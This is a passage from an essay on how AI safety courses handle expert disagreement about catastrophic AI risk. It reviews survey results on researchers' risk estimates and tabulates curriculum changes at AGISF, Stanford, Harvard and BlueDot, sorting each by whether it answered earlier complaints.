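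Disagreements about priorities are harder to settle. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against the certainty of wage theft. Evidence can rule out some positions, such as the view that AI does no harm today, but it leaves reasonable people a good deal of room to weigh the two harms differently. A course that treats this question as settled needs to argue for that in more than two sentences of an introduction.

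A weakness of the criterion is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and in a course on AI safety that person usually finds the case for catastrophic risk convincing. A designer who thinks the case is conclusive will see no reasonable alternative and will sincerely teach it as settled. One check is to ask whether well-informed people who have studied the argument still reject it. Their disagreement is evidence that the question is open, though it is not what makes the question open.

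Some courses begin with the disagreement. The description of Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* includes the question of why some people rank AI risks with pandemics and nuclear war while others consider the concerns overhyped. It also raises the question of whether misalignment might pose a catastrophic risk at all. The guest lecturers are alignment researchers, however, so students may hear the case that the concerns are overhyped only from people who disagree with it.

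### How divided are the experts?

The 2023 survey that Hendrycks cites for his dates also asked about risk. Grace and colleagues published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

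A recruiter can therefore truthfully say that up to half of AI researchers see a one in ten chance of something like extinction, while a skeptic can truthfully say that most of them expect things to go well. The 2023 post on recruiting criticized this habit of quoting one figure without mentioning how widely experts differ. Only about 15 percent of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than the rest.

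Experts are also divided about capability. In a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may have changed their minds, since models have improved a lot since then, and not only through scaling. Marcus would also give the same answer to this question as a researcher who expects AGI soon by some new method.

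Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, and the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

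Disagreement in a survey doesn't prove that the question is open if most of the unconcerned respondents haven't encountered the argument. They may disagree only because they haven't thought about it. A safety researcher could compare them to people who doubt a theorem without having seen the proof.

The same pattern could also arise because people who already find a subject gripping are more likely to learn its vocabulary than people who find it implausible. A survey of theologians would similarly find that the people most familiar with arguments for God's existence are unusually likely to believe in God. We can't tell from Field's result which explanation is right, and his sample is small.

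Essays by Pope, Turner and Grace show, better than the surveys do, that informed people can disagree with the argument. All three know the vocabulary as well as anybody, and Turner proved some of the theorems, but they still reject important steps.

People inside the field are divided too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked, among other things, what big mistakes the community had made, and told the experts to give their own views rather than defer to others. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a post summarizing the interviews, noticed that the complaints fell into two groups that seemed aimed at each other. Some experts wanted the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme. Others wanted it to be more independent of the leading AI companies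 and to focus more on policy.

All of these surveys and interviews predate the incidents of 2026, which may have moved opinion in either direction. The results still show that a course can't honestly report what experts think in one number.

### What was revised

The table lists changes that might have been responses to complaints. "Documented response" means someone involved, or a reporter who spoke to them, connects the change to earlier complaints. "Plausible response" means the change answers a known complaint, but nobody has said the two are connected. "Coincidence in time" means the change came after complaints but has a better explanation or no visible link to them.

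| Change | What came before it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AGISF, by October 2021: Ngo adds part of Carlsmith's report to the core readings | A participant's comment about whether AI will have goals | Documented response, though the report was optional again in 2022 |
| AGISF, 2022: Ngo replaces "deceive" with "misled" | An unconvinced reader's objection to the word | Documented response |
| Harvard and MIT groups, about fall 2022: reading moves into meetings, texts get shorter | Participants' feedback | Documented response, about format |
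| Stanford AI Alignment, about 2022–23: more counterarguments, by hearsay | Unknown | Plausible response, if it happened |
| Stanford AI Alignment, 2023: the group stops giving away *Superintelligence* | The discovery of an old racist message by Bostrom | Documented response, but to the message |
| Stanford extinction class, by July 2023: Luby reorders his AI lessons to show imminent risks | Criticism that worry about rogue AI hides more immediate dangers | Plausible response |
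| Queens College, spring 2025: Angelou teaches a later version of her course | The 2023 comments on her syllabus | Coincidence in time |
| Harvard, fall 2025: Barak assigns *AI as Normal Technology* in week 1 | His request for suggestions, to which nobody on the forum replied with the essay | Coincidence in time |
| Stanford CS120, fall 2025: a lecture called "Beyond the Hype" | General criticism of AI hype | Coincidence in time |
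| BlueDot, between April and September 2026: a lesson on objections | Years of requests for counterarguments | Plausible response |

Most of the documented changes followed narrow requests. Ngo could replace "deceive" in a minute because his critic had pointed to a particular claim and he didn't have to give up anything else to fix it. A request for "more counterarguments" is much harder to satisfy, since the designer has to find a text, judge it and drop something to make room. A participant who wants a critic added would probably do better to name the essay, the week it belongs in and the reading it should replace.

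In a well-documented change, Stanford AI Alignment dropped *Superintelligence* because of what Bostrom had once written about race, not for the sake of balance. The change added no critics, and students may have lost something, because the book sets out in full the argument that Turner and others criticize.

Barak's choice has a simpler explanation than outside pressure. He wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he has never been able to teach from someone else's material and didn't intend to adapt any curriculum wholesale, so he didn't inherit the omissions of an older reading list. He was also choosing his readings a few months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out. He received suggestions on social media, and somebody may have recommended the essay there.

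BlueDot's new lesson is the most important of the plausible cases because so many people take its courses. It matches what the AGISF participant had asked for several years earlier. But the lesson was part of a redesign that followed the attack on Hugging Face, when many applicants would have had new questions, and BlueDot could have had its own reasons for adding it.

Some revisions are probably never recorded. AI Safety USC, a student group in Los Angeles, tells members that it will sometimes adjust its curriculum "in real time" to suit the discussion. If a member asked for a skeptic's reading in week 2 and the group added one in week 3, outsiders wouldn't know. Organizers could add a dated line under each reading list saying what had changed and why, which would take a few minutes and would settle most of the doubtful rows in the table.
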